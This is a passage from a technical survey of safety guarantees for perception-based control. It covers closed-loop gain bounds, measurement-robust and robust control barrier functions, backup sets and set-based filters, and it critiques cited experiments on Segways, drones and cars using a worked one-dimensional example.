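- A small convolutional network, with one convolutional layer and a linear fit on top, learned from about 30,000 images.
- A visual odometry method matched each new image with a database of about 200 images from known positions and calculated the position from the matching features.

In all three cases the error grew with the distance from the nearest training point, roughly as the slope model requires. The researchers then compared LQG and L1 controllers designed with the gain condition to LQG and L1 controllers designed without it. LQG control minimises an average cost, assuming random Gaussian noise, while L1 control minimises the worst deviation under errors of bounded size.

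Over 200 runs, the controllers with the gain condition stayed near the training data. The others drifted away until perception failed and control failed with it. The failure of the plain L1 controller is more instructive, because that design already accounts for the worst error of a given size, but not for the size changing as the machine moves.

The plots of the median and quartiles of the tracking error fit the theorem, but they are weak evidence for a worst-case claim, since a quarter of the runs lie above the upper quartile. The simulated car followed the linear model exactly, so the tests do not show what happens when the model is slightly wrong. In the 100 runs covered by the poster, the plain controllers failed less often with visual odometry than with the convolutional network, and the researchers link this to the different slopes of the two error functions. Visual odometry can jump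 when it matches the wrong features, so the smoothness assumption may not hold for it, but no such failure occurred with the robust controllers.

### Dense data in place of a robust controller

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) ask when an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller, which treats the network's reading as the truth, is good enough. Such a controller needs a network whose error is small everywhere in the region of operation. Dean and Recht give an extreme example of why small error in only part of the region is not enough.

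Their example is an unstable system with one state. The learned map is exact throughout an interval except at a single point, where it returns zero, and it also returns zero everywhere outside the interval. A short series of targets inside the interval brings the state exactly to the bad point. The false reading there makes the next move end at the edge of the interval, where the controller reads zero and does nothing, so the state grows without limit. The map's average error inside the interval is zero, because a single point has no weight in an average over a continuous range.

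Suppose instead that the error is at most ε wherever the measured part of the state is within r of the origin, and that with perfect readings the machine would stay within a smaller distance m. Dean and Recht's tolerable error is then

ε ≤ (r − m)/G.

With r = 1, m = 0.2 and G = 4/3, the limit is 0.6, as before, because the nominal motion again uses 0.2 of the available room. Below this limit, the performance loss from using the learned map instead of a perfect one grows in proportion to ε, and the constant of proportionality is again a closed-loop gain.

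To get a network with such a uniform bound, they use a simple method, Nadaraya–Watson regression, which estimates the position as a weighted average of the recorded positions of all training images similar to the current one. The error has two sources. Images within the chosen range of similarity come from slightly different positions, and the recorded positions are noisy because they came from a cheap sensor. A narrower range reduces the first source of error but increases the second, because it leaves fewer images to average over.

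If the training run samples the whole region evenly, the bound on the extra control cost from using the learned map shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p + 4)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Here T is the number of samples and p is the number of state components that determine the image. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data for p = 1 and 64 times as much for p = 2. If the image depends on all six coordinates of a camera's position and orientation, it takes 1,024 times as much. Dean and Recht propose the method for problems of low dimension.

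Their simulations in CARLA show that the guarantee holds only in the region covered by training data. A drone with a camera pointing down from 40 m collected 2,000 images while circling at radii between 35 and 45 m. It could follow an ellipse with half-axes of about 38 and 40 m. When the shorter half-axis was 32 m, the path left the region with training data, the errors grew, and the drone lost control. Its readings were briefly accurate again later, but too late for it to regain control.

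A simulated car failed on a path well inside the region where it had collected images. A dashboard camera's image depends on the direction the car faces as well as its position, and the training runs had covered few directions at each position. A path is therefore near the training data only if it is near in every quantity that changes the image. The same car completed the path using SLAM, a technique that extends the map as the car drives.

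### Extensions to changing error bounds and nonlinear machines

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* covers linear plants with a fixed controller. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers* (2025) also lets the error depend on the state, but it uses a predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and carries out the beginning of the plan. It adopts the model in which perception noise is small near the training data and bounded around it, and argues that a Gaussian model does not suit this noise. The difference between the vehicle's true state and the plan is the sum of the estimation error and the difference between the estimate and the plan. The method keeps each within its own set, so the plan has to leave a margin for both.

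*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends system level synthesis to nonlinear systems controlled from images of at least 512 by 512 pixels. A pretrained vision network and a learned projection reduce each image to a few numbers. A model predicts these numbers from the state, with an error bound that depends on the state. The method then optimises a planned trajectory together with the system responses around it.

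Its safety condition applies the gain calculation to one constraint and one moment at a time. For each past picture, it multiplies the error bound where the machine was at the time by the displacement that a unit error in that picture would cause. In the running example with K = 2 and a picture every 0.25 time units, suppose the error bound is 0.6 for the latest picture but was 0.2 for all earlier ones. Applying the 0.6 bound to every picture would allow a deviation of 1.2, which is outside the safe set. Using each picture's own bound gives 0.57 × 0.6 + 1.43 × 0.2 = 0.63, which is well inside. A short stretch of poor readings therefore does little harm if the readings before it were good.

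Because the trajectory is part of the optimisation, the planner can also choose a route through places where the readings are better, which methods that design the estimator and the controller separately cannot do. In simulation, the method steered a car with 4 state components and a quadrotor with 10 using images, and stabilised a humanoid robot with 59 during a backflip using partial state measurements. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, the runs stayed within the predicted margins and avoided the obstacles.

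These guarantees cover a manoeuvre of fixed length, whereas forward invariance applies for all future time. They also depend on error bounds that Leeman and colleagues calibrated on data, so an image that produces a larger error than any in the calibration data could still take the machine outside its margins.

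## Bounds from measurement-robust control barrier functions

The closed-loop gain applies to a linear plant with a linear controller. A safety filter is nonlinear even when its plant is linear, because it changes only some inputs. Dean and colleagues therefore bound the effect of a perception error at each instant instead of adding up its effects over time. If the filter's input satisfies the barrier inequality at the true state for every error within ε, the state cannot leave the safe set while the error stays within ε, regardless of earlier errors.

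### From the worst case to a margin

Let c(x, u) = Lf h(x) + Lg h(x)·u + α(h(x)), so that the barrier inequality is c(x, u) ≥ 0. Given a reading x̂, the true state can be any x within ε of x̂. An input is guaranteed to be safe if c(x, u) ≥ 0 at all of these states.

A filter cannot easily impose this requirement directly, because each possible state adds a linear constraint on u and there are infinitely many possible states. Dean and colleagues add that it is hard to check in advance whether a suitable input exists for an arbitrary barrier function.

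They instead evaluate c at the reading and subtract the most by which it can differ at the true state. Each of its three parts has a Lipschitz constant, which limits the difference:

- The drift term Lf h differs by at most L1·ε, where L1 is its Lipschitz constant.
- The term α(h) differs by at most L2·ε.
- The input term Lg h·u differs by at most L3·ε·‖u‖, where L3 is the Lipschitz constant of Lg h and ‖u‖ is the length of the input vector.

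L1 is simply a constant here and has nothing to do with the L1 norm of the previous section. Adding the three differences gives

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε(L1 + L2 + L3·‖u‖).

If the right-hand side is at least zero, so is the left. The filter can therefore use the condition

Lf h(x̂) + Lg h(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(L1 + L2 + L3·‖u‖),

which contains only the reading and known constants. A function h is a measurement-robust control barrier function (MR-CBF) if, for every reading that a state in the safe set can produce, some input satisfies this condition strictly. The bound ε may differ from one reading to the next. With ε = 0 the condition is the ordinary barrier inequality.

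By the main theorem, a controller keeps the system in the safe set if it meets the condition, its output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes, and the error stays within ε. The proof uses the chain of inequalities above and then applies the standard theorem for ordinary barrier functions.

In the running example dx/dt = x + u, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = 2h, the constants on |x| ≤ 1 are L1 = 4, L2 = 4 and L3 = 2. At a reading of 0.9, c is −1.24 − 1.8u, so an ordinary filter with a nominal input of zero applies u = −0.69. If ε is 0.1, the true state could be 1, where the drift is +1 and the state would leave the safe set at a rate of 0.31.

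The MR-CBF condition is −1.24 − 1.8u ≥ 0.8 + 0.2|u|, which gives u = −1.275. The state then moves inwards at 0.275. An input of −1 would be enough for every state between 0.8 and 1, so the Lipschitz constants make the filter's input about a quarter larger than necessary.

The theorem takes the Lipschitz constants over the safe set, but a state near the edge can have a reading outside that set, where the slopes may be steeper. In the running example, Lf h falls by 0.42, from −2 at x = 1 to −2.42 at x̂ = 1.1, while the penalty allows for only 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. This is harmless here because a reading beyond the edge makes the filter push back harder. Taking the constants over |x| ≤ 1 + ε fixes the problem in general.

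### Why large inputs become costly

The first two penalty terms do not depend on the input, but the third is proportional to the input's size, because the filter's estimate of how strongly the input affects h can be off by as much as L3·ε.

At a reading of 0.9, each unit of push to the left seems to raise dh/dt by 1.8, but the increase is only 1.6 if the true state is 0.8. The condition uses the lower figure. At a reading of 0.05, the true state may lie on either side of zero, and a push to the left raises h on one side and lowers it on the other. Each unit of push then has an apparent gain of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, so pushing harder makes the condition harder to satisfy.

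The penalty also changes the optimisation problem. An ordinary safety filter solves a quadratic program, whose constraints are linear in u. The MR-CBF filter instead requires a linear expression in u to be at least a multiple of the length of u. This is a second-order cone constraint, so the filter solves a second-order cone program, which is convex and has reliable solvers. With a single input, as in the running example, the constraint splits into two linear ones and the problem remains a quadratic program.

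With two inputs, the allowed inputs form a region in the plane. If ‖Lg h‖ is larger than L3·ε, the region is bounded by one branch of a hyperbola and extends indefinitely in the helpful direction. If ‖Lg h‖ is smaller, the region is the inside of an ellipse, which rules out all large inputs, or it is empty if the drift is not safe by itself.

The length ‖u‖ also makes it harder to prove that the controller changes smoothly enough with the reading, as the theorem requires. For an ordinary filter, this property follows from its explicit formula, but that derivation fails when ‖u‖ appears in the constraint. Dean and colleagues prove the property only for a filter whose slack variable lets it violate the condition, and they leave the strict version for future work.

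### Turning the condition into an error limit

So far, the filter has been adapted to a given ε. The same condition also bounds ε for a given barrier function, and there are two ways to satisfy it.

If ‖Lg h(x̂)‖ exceeds L3·ε (the steering branch), each unit of input in the best direction adds more to the condition's margin than the worst-case error removes, so a large enough input satisfies the condition whatever the drift is. If ‖Lg h(x̂)‖ is at most L3·ε (the drift branch), the best worst-case input is zero. The drift must then satisfy the condition alone, which requires Lf h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) to exceed ε(L1 + L2).

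Both branches refer to the reading. A requirement on the network should refer to the true state, because nobody knows in advance which reading the network will give there. At the reading, ‖Lg h‖ may be smaller than at the true state by up to L3·ε, so the steering branch is certain to hold only if ‖Lg h(x)‖ exceeds 2·L3·ε. The same reasoning doubles the penalty in the drift branch. The tolerable error at a state x is therefore

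ε̄(x) = max{ ‖Lg h(x)‖/(2·L3), (Lf h(x) + α(h(x)))/(2(L1 + L2)) }.

The factor of 2 arises because the reading can be up to ε from the true state, and the filter must allow for states up to ε from the reading, which can be up to 2ε from the true state.

If the error is below ε̄(x) at every state in the safe set, h is an MR-CBF and the theorem applies. This condition is not necessary, since an MR-CBF may also exist for larger errors. Dean and colleagues use this state-dependent limit to decide where to collect training images.

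### The running example

With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = 2h, the steering branch gives |x|/2, and the drift branch gives (1 − 2x²)/8 because Lf h + α(h) = 2 − 4x².

| Distance from centre, \|x\| | Steering branch | Drift branch | Tolerable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.5 |

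The tolerable error is smallest near |x| = 0.22, where the two branches meet at 0.112. It is larger closer to the centre, where the drift is weaker, and further out, where the input affects h more strongly, and it is largest at the edge. A network with the same error bound everywhere must keep its error below 0.112, or below 0.104 if the constants cover |x| ≤ 1 + ε.

A steeper α slightly increases the tolerable error. For α(h) = ch, the smallest tolerable error is (√(1 + c/(c + 2)) − 1)/2, which is 0.077 for c = 1, 0.112 for c = 2, and below 0.208 for all c.

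### Where the loss arises

The previous sections showed that some memoryless controller keeps this system safe for any error bound below 1. The formula gives about a ninth of that. Four successively stricter requirements, all with α(h) = 2h where it applies, show where the rest goes:

| Requirement | Largest error bound |
|---|---|
| Some memoryless controller keeps \|x\| ≤ 1 | just below 1 |
| For each reading, one input satisfies the barrier inequality at every possible state | 0.71 |
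| For each reading, some input satisfies the MR-CBF condition | 0.22 |
| The error is below ε̄(x) at every state | 0.11 |

The first loss comes from the barrier inequality, which limits how fast h may fall everywhere in the safe set, whereas forward invariance only restricts the motion at the edge. When the reading is zero, the best input is zero by symmetry, and for α(h) = 2h the drift then satisfies the inequality only up to |x| = 0.71. A steeper α moves this limit towards 1.

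The Lipschitz constants cause the largest loss. Suppose the reading is 0.3 and ε is 0.3, so the true state lies between 0 and 0.6. With zero input, c is 2 at x = 0 and 0.56 at x = 0.6, so this input is safe at every possible state. But the MR-CBF condition has no solution at this reading, where Lf h + α(h) is 1.64, less than the fixed penalty of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. A nonzero input does not help, because Lg h and L3·ε are both 0.6 in size, so its penalty cancels any gain.

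Part of the problem is that the constants describe the steepest slope anywhere in the safe set. The drift term and α(h) are steepest at the edge and almost flat at the centre, but the penalty is the same everywhere. If the filter recalculated the constants for each reading, using only the states consistent with that reading, the 0.22 in the table would become 0.32.

The condition also adds up worst cases that belong to different states. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The system is dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, with h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h. The measured state is 1, and the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. At the measured state Lg h is zero, so the control input appears to have no effect on h, and no input satisfies the MR-CBF condition.

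Replacing the Lipschitz constants with exact ranges would not help in this example, because separate ranges ignore that Lg h and Lf h + α(h) depend on the same unknown state. Over the possible states, Lg h varies from about −0.18 to 0.22, and Lf h + α(h) from about −0.10 to 0.46. If any value of one could occur with any value of the other, no input would satisfy the barrier inequality for every pair. But Lg h is lowest when the state is 0.95, which is also where Lf h + α(h) is highest, and Tan and colleagues show that u = 2 satisfies the inequality at every possible state.

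*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) similarly splits the effect of the error into two parts. The first comes from the drift and α(h), and a filter can compute its worst value over the possible states before choosing an input. The second is the mismatch (Lg h(x) − Lg h(x̂))·u, which depends on the chosen input. Once the filter has allowed for that worst value, only the mismatch can make the barrier inequality fail at the true state.

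The last loss in the table, from 0.22 to 0.11, comes from the factor 2. A designer with one error bound for the whole safe set can avoid this loss by checking the MR-CBF condition at every possible reading instead of using ε̄(x). The factor is useful when the bound varies with the true state, such as when some regions have more training data than others.

Much of the loss comes from the proof, not the controller. In the running example, a filter built for ε = 0.2 with a nominal input of zero applies an input of −1 at a reading of 0.5 and a more negative input at higher readings. Since an input of −1 balances the drift at x = 1, this filter keeps the state safe for every error up to 0.5, although the theorem covers only errors up to 0.2.

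The choice of barrier function matters even more. The same safe set |x| ≤ 1 also follows from two barrier functions, 1 − x for the right-hand edge and 1 + x for the left. These are straight lines, so Lg h is the same at every state and L3 is zero. With α(h) = 2h, L1 is 1 and L2 is 2, and the two conditions are

2 − 3x̂ − u ≥ 3ε and 2 + 3x̂ + u ≥ 3ε.

The input u = −3x̂ satisfies both conditions for every ε up to 2/3. Adding the conditions gives 4 ≥ 6ε, so no input satisfies both for a larger ε. This limit equals the tolerable error 1 − 1/K of the controller u = −Kx̂ with K = 3, and a steeper α can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. For this system, the low figure of 0.11 comes from describing the safe set by a parabola. Real machines rarely allow such a simple solution, because the effect of the input usually changes with the state.

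Nanayakkara and colleagues confirm that the MR-CBF condition is stricter than the ordinary CBF condition. Some systems have a CBF but no MR-CBF. Rober and colleagues add that an MR-CBF gives strong guarantees for the original safe set but can become difficult or impossible to find as the error grows.

### Input limits and slack variables

The steering branch assumes that the filter can apply an arbitrarily large input, although real motors have a maximum torque. The proof of the formula explicitly lets the size of the input grow without limit.

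With an input limit U, the input can add at most U·(‖Lg h(x)‖ − 2·L3·ε) to the condition at the true state, and this must offset any unsafe drift. At the edge of the running example, the limit lowers the tolerable error from 0.5 to (U − 1)/(2U + 8), which is 0.32 for U = 10 and 0.083 for U = 2. The smallest tolerable error without an input limit was 0.112, and it remains the smallest unless U is below about 2.45, where the value at the edge is smaller.

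The actual system is less sensitive than this calculation suggests. The controller u = −x̂/(1 − ε), cut off at ±2, still pushes inward with magnitude at least 1 at the edge for every error up to ε, so an input limit of 2 does not change the exact limit of 1.

When no input satisfies the condition, the usual remedy is the slack term, here written δ, which relaxes it to

c(x̂, u) ≥ ε(L1 + L2 + L3·‖u‖) − δ,

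and the filter minimises the change to the nominal input plus pδ², where p is a large number. The original guarantee is gone wherever δ is above zero.

A weaker guarantee remains if δ stays small. In the running example with α(h) = 2h, if δ never exceeds 0.2, then dh/dt ≥ −2h − 0.2 at the true state, so h cannot fall below −0.1 and the state stays within |x| ≤ 1.05. This holds only if the error bound and the Lipschitz constants are also valid in the strip just outside the safe set. Dean et al. and Cosner et al. both refer to projection-to-state safety, a theory that relates the size of violations like δ to how far the system can leave its safe set.

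The slack can also be large when the machine is in no danger. At a reading of 0.3 with ε = 0.3, the filter needs δ = 0.76 even though zero input is safe at every possible state. Logged slack values are therefore a poor measure of how close the machine came to danger.

### When the error exceeds the assumed bound

The theorem does not apply when the error exceeds ε or the system starts outside the safe set. If no MR-CBF exists for the network's actual error, a designer might build the filter for a smaller one, but Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that the MR-CBF theory offers no guarantee in that case.

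They illustrate it with the cubic system from Tan and colleagues' example, started at x = 1.3, just outside the safe set. The MR-CBF controller handled small constant errors, but beyond a certain error the state grew without limit. A robust barrier function that does not require a known error bound kept the state within a bounded region. The comparison favours the second method because the MR-CBF theorem does not cover that starting point, although a disturbance could put a real machine there.

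### The simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway moving in a straight line. The safe set limits the Segway's pitch, the angle at which its body leans. Two barrier functions, one for leaning forwards and one for backwards, keep the body from tilting towards a limit faster than a rate proportional to the remaining angle.

Both wheels receive the same torque, so the filter chooses only one number, and a torque that helps one barrier function harms the other. The steering branch of the formula therefore does not apply directly, because a large torque would violate one of the conditions even if the motor could supply it. The paper instead derives a joint condition, which holds if zero torque satisfies both barrier functions or, otherwise, if a torque that satisfies one leaves the other with enough reserve. This resembles the running example, where the sum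 of the conditions for the two straight-line barrier functions set the limit.

The first test used a constant error of 0.2 in the pitch angle and a matching bound of ε = 0.2. The MR-CBF filter kept the Segway inside the safe set, which the ordinary filter had failed to do.

In the second test, a virtual camera with a fixed viewpoint filmed the Segway 15 times a second, and a regression model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from the images. The 800 labelled training images covered a grid of positions and angles. The labels included random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to simulate a cheap sensor. The researchers chose the model's settings to minimise its average error on held-out images, although the theorem depends on the largest error.

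The two filters started from the same state but followed different paths, so they received different images and had different perception errors. The MR-CBF filter, again built for ε = 0.2, stayed safe with a largest error of 0.201, while the ordinary filter failed with a largest error of 0.183. This indicates that the margin kept the MR-CBF filter safe. Dean and colleagues also compared the model's errors on validation images with the tolerable error calculated for each state, and none exceeded it.

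*ATOM-CBF* points out that earlier tests of such error bounds used constant offsets or classical models, such as this kernel ridge regression, rather than deep networks, which are much more likely to fail on unfamiliar images.

### Backup sets

An MR-CBF filter needs a barrier function, and finding one is hard when the motors are weak. For example, a Segway may be required to stay within 2 m of its starting point. To brake, it must first lean back, which it does by briefly driving its wheels forwards. If it is travelling at full speed just short of the 2 m limit, no input can stop it in time, so the set of states that meet the requirement is not control invariant.

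Reachability analysis can compute the largest control invariant set inside a given set, but the computation becomes infeasible when the state has many components. Cosner and colleagues use backup sets instead. The method starts with a small set that is known to be control invariant and a backup controller that keeps the system in it. For the Segway, the backup controller is a standard linear controller that brings the machine upright and to rest, and the backup set contains states from which this controller is known to succeed. The set moves with the Segway but may not extend beyond the 2 m limit.

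The method then enlarges this small set. A state belongs to the larger set if the backup controller, starting from there, would keep the system within the limit for the next T seconds and bring it into the backup set by the end. Switching to the backup controller is safe from every such state, so the larger set is control invariant. The set needs no explicit formula, because the onboard computer can check both requirements by simulating the backup manoeuvre from the current state.

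The filter turns each requirement into a barrier inequality and chooses the input closest to the driver's command that satisfies them all, rather than waiting until it has to switch. The position limit must hold at every moment of the simulated manoeuvre, which again means infinitely many constraints, so the filter checks only a few moments and adds a small margin for the time in between. With checks 0.2 s apart, a state that moves by at most 1 unit per second and an h that changes by at most 1 per unit, the margin is 0.1, because no moment is more than 0.1 s from a check.

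To allow for measurement error, Cosner and colleagues subtract an MR-CBF penalty from each of these inequalities, each with its own Lipschitz constants. They found some constants by inspecting the equations of motion and others by sampling states in simulation and taking the largest gradient. Sampling can miss a steeper slope, as can the grid that Dean and colleagues used.

The theorem assumes that for every state in the enlarged set, some input satisfies all the tightened inequalities. The backup controller does not guarantee this, because although it is safe when the computer knows the true state, the penalties can rule out every input, including the backup controller's own. Cosner and colleagues note that a slack variable would ensure a solution, and they leave the question of when one exists without it to future work.

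### The Segway on hardware

In a simulation with the 2 m limit, the researchers made every position reading 0.4 m too low and drove the Segway forwards at 1 m/s. With the ordinary backup-set filter, the true position crossed the limit after 3 seconds. With the measurement-robust version and an error bound of 0.4 m, the true position stayed within the limit.

They then repeated the test on a modified Ninebot Segway, in what they describe as the first hardware demonstration of MR-CBFs. An Intel RealSense T265 stereo camera estimated the position, using software that combines images with motion-sensor data and builds a map as it goes. Wheel encoders and an inertial sensor measured the speed, pitch and pitch rate. The researchers treated these measurements as accurate and made the filter robust only to position error. To bound that error, they compared the camera's estimates with those from a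 motion capture system and from the wheel encoders, which agreed closely with motion capture on short runs. They set the bound at 0.4 m for all readings.

The filter simulated the backup manoeuvre one second ahead in 5 ms steps and solved a second-order cone program with five unknowns at each update. Torque was limited to ±20 Nm. The driver steered the Segway towards a wall of yellow boxes. The ordinary filter had failed this test after 6.7 seconds, but the robust filter kept both the true and the estimated position within the limit.

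The trial is limited evidence for the theory, partly because the researchers report only one run with each filter. In addition, the position error has no effect on how a Segway balances on flat ground. It only shifts the machine along the track, so a designer could have achieved the same protection by keeping the ordinary filter and lowering the limit from 2 m to 1.6 m. The distinctive part of the MR-CBF condition is its penalty on large inputs. This penalty matters when an error changes the apparent effect of the motors, as a wrong pitch angle can, but the hardware trial did not test such an error.

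The 0.4 m bound is also an observed error plus a margin. Position estimates that build on earlier estimates tend to drift, so a longer drive or a darker street could produce an error above 0.4 m, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

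## Other robust safety filters and what they do as errors grow

In the running example dx/dt = x + u, the function h = 1 − x² with α(h) = 2h is an ordinary CBF, but it stops being an MR-CBF once the error bound exceeds 0.22. Several later filters are still of some use at larger error bounds.

### A margin that does not depend on the error bound

Nanayakkara and colleagues tighten the barrier inequality by a margin that depends only on y = ‖Lg h(x)‖. A typical choice gives the condition

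Lf h(x) + Lg h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ γ1·y + γ2·y²,

where the designer picks the positive constants γ1 and γ2. If some input satisfies this strictly at every state, h is a robust control barrier function (R-CBF). The condition contains neither ε nor any Lipschitz constant. Without input limits, every CBF is also an R-CBF. Where y is zero, the margin vanishes and the ordinary inequality remains, and everywhere else a large enough input satisfies the condition. The filter solves the same kind of quadratic program as before, with the reading x̂ in place of x.

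A margin proportional to y makes sense because a perception error reaches the plant only through the input. A controller k that receives x̂ applies k(x̂) instead of k(x). The difference is an input error, and an input error of size D changes dh/dt by at most D·y. At the true state, therefore,

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + γ1·y + γ2·y² − D·y.

If D is at most γ1, the margin offsets the last term and the original safe set stays forward invariant. If D is larger, the sum of the last three terms can be negative, with a minimum of −(D − γ1)²/(4γ2) at y = (D − γ1)/(2γ2). Then h cannot fall below the level at which α(h) equals this minimum, so the system stays in a somewhat larger set.

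If the controller has a Lipschitz constant Lk, an error of at most ε gives D ≤ Lk·ε. The original set is then safe for errors up to γ1/Lk, and larger errors enlarge the set gradually. Many controllers have no Lipschitz constant that holds everywhere. For these, Nanayakkara and colleagues prove the same result inside a bounded region around the safe set. Their guarantee holds only up to a threshold, beyond which the state might leave that region.

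With only the γ1 term (γ2 = 0), the original set is safe for errors up to the threshold, but nothing limits how far larger errors can push the system outside it. With only the γ2 term (γ1 = 0), an older method called input-to-state safety, that distance is always limited, but even the smallest error enlarges the set.

### The thresholds in the running example

With γ1 = γ2 = 0.5 and a nominal input of zero, the filter does nothing while the reading x̂ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5 it applies u = 1/x̂ − 3x̂ − 0.5. The slope of u is steepest just past 0.5, where it is −7, so Lk is 7 and the proven threshold is 0.5/7 = 0.071. For an error bound of 0.5, D is 3.5 and the formula gives h ≥ −2.25, which means |x| ≤ 1.80.

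The filter does better than this. At x = 1, every reading of 0.67 or more produces an input of −1 or stronger, which is enough to balance the drift. The exact tolerable error is therefore 0.33. With errors of up to 0.5, the state never exceeds 1.21.

Raising γ1 has a different effect on the two figures:

| γ1 (with γ2 = 0.5) | Proven threshold γ1/Lk | Exact tolerable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 0.33 |
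| 1 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

A large γ1 makes the filter act earlier and more abruptly, so Lk grows faster than γ1 and the proven threshold shrinks. The exact tolerance keeps growing because here it depends only on the filter's output for readings within ε of the edge, while Lk measures the steepest slope anywhere. As with the high gains discussed earlier, the tolerance keeps growing only if the controller reacts continuously.

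### Simulations and the comparison with MR-CBFs

In their corridor simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues gave the robot a path that weaves between −2 and 2, beyond the walls at −1 and 1. The error always made the robot appear further inside the corridor than it was. For an error size of 0.25, the version with γ1 = 0 let the robot leave the corridor, though by less than the ordinary filter, and versions with large enough values of γ1 and γ2 kept it inside. But when the real error was only 0.1, the version with γ1 = γ2 = 2 kept the robot near the middle instead of letting it follow its path. They suggest starting with small constants and raising them step by step, and they also describe a variant whose margin shrinks deep inside the safe set.

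Unlike the MR-CBF theorem, the R-CBF result also covers states outside the safe set, where the condition draws the state back in. This explains why the two controllers behaved differently in the earlier test that started at x = 1.3.

The MR-CBF condition is used to check whether a filter can keep the system in exactly a given safe set under a given error bound. The R-CBF result instead starts from a finished filter and gives a set for each size of error, so it doesn't fully determine a requirement for a network until someone decides how large a set is acceptable. If the walls are at |x| = 1, a designer can define h on a smaller set so that the enlarged set still fits between them. Choosing how much smaller requires knowing ε, so the network again has to meet a fixed error limit.

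Tan and colleagues raise two further objections. Even when the designer knows which states are possible, there is no systematic way to choose the values of γ1 and γ2 that best use that knowledge. And when the theorem guarantees only that the system stays in an enlarged set, there may still be an input that would have kept it in the original one.

### One input for every possible state

MR-CBF and R-CBF filters evaluate the barrier inequality at the reading and add a margin. Rober and colleagues call such filters point-based. A set-based filter instead looks for one input that satisfies the inequality at every state compatible with the reading. Dean and colleagues found this requirement too hard to impose directly.

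Tan and colleagues make the problem tractable by working with the constraint's coefficients instead of the states. Each possible state gives one pair of numbers, a = Lg h and b = Lf h + α(h), and the input must satisfy a·u + b ≥ 0 for every pair. (With several inputs, a is a vector.) For a fixed u, this inequality is linear in a and b, so if it holds for two pairs, it also holds for every point between them. The set of pairs can therefore be replaced by its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, without ruling out any safe input.

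In the running example, a = −2x and b = 2 − 4x², so the pairs lie on the arch-shaped curve b = 2 − a². The lower edge of the hull is the straight line between the two ends of the arch, so only these ends matter. With a reading of 0.3 and ε = 0.3, they are (0, 2) and (−1.2, 0.56). Zero input satisfies the condition at both ends, although the MR-CBF condition had no solution here. At a reading of zero, the line crosses a = 0 at a height of 2 − 4ε². A safe input exists as long as this height is not negative, which holds up to about ε = 0.71. The barrier inequality itself has the same limit, so the method tolerates as much error as the inequality allows.

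For larger systems, suppose the hull is a polytope, a region with flat faces. Finding the lowest value of a·u + b over the polytope is a linear program. By linear programming duality, this value is at least zero exactly when there are non-negative numbers, one per face, that satisfy a few linear conditions. The filter solves for these numbers and the input together in a single quadratic program. Tan and colleagues derive a similar formulation for ellipsoids. In either case, the computer must compute the hull, or a slightly larger shape that contains it, before every update.

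*GUARDIAN* applies the same idea with a different test of safety. It uses a precomputed value function V that is at least zero at exactly those states from which the controller can keep the system safe against every disturbance. At run time, network verification tools supply a box of possible states. The filter lets the nominal input through if V would be at least zero after the next step from every state in the box. Otherwise it applies the input that maximizes the lowest of these next-step values.

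The proof needs a single input direction that does not lower V for any possible state near the edge of the safe set. Near the right-hand edge of a runway, for example, steering left is such a direction. If the system has only one input, the filter pushes as hard as it can in this direction, which is at least as good at the true state as whatever input that state requires. This works even if the lowest value over the box is negative, because the aircraft is not in the states that produce that value. In the taxiing example, small changes to the camera image, chosen to mislead the network, drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway. The filtered aircraft started from the same point and stayed on the runway, and the filter took about 0.03 seconds of computing per step.

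### Which side to pass an obstacle

No such common direction exists when a robot heads straight for an obstacle. Suppose a robot that controls its velocity directly approaches a round pillar. It measures its position as 0.5 m short of the pillar's centre and exactly in line with it, with a sideways error of up to 0.1 m. Let h be the squared distance from the centre minus the squared radius. Each metre per second of leftward speed raises dh/dt by 0.2 if the robot is really 0.1 m to the left of the line, but lowers it by 0.2 if the robot is 0.1 m to the right.

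A set-based filter has to satisfy both cases, so any sideways speed makes its condition harder to meet. The closest input it accepts to driving straight ahead is therefore driving straight ahead more slowly, so the robot creeps towards the pillar and stalls. It would turn if the reading lay more than 0.1 m to one side, because the same sideways direction would then lead away from the pillar from every possible position.

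A point-based filter does not get stuck in this way. If the reading lies 0.02 m to the left, the filter steers left. But the robot may really be 0.08 m to the right, and it then crosses in front of the pillar with less clearance than the filter calculates. Point-based filters tend to fail by collision, while set-based filters tend to fail by standing still.

Rober and colleagues propose a compromise, which they call a drift-measurement-robust CBF. The filter takes the worst value of Lf h + α(h) over all possible states but evaluates Lg h only at the reading:

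min over possible states s of [Lf h(s) + α(h(s))] + Lg h(x̂)·u ≥ 0.

It therefore still picks a side, and only the mismatch in Lg h described earlier can make the inequality fail at the true state.

To catch this case, the researchers check the input after the filter chooses it. They compute the gap G between the input's effect on h at the reading and its worst effect at any possible state. If the left-hand side of the condition is at least G, the input satisfies the barrier inequality at every possible state. If this holds throughout, the safe set is forward invariant.

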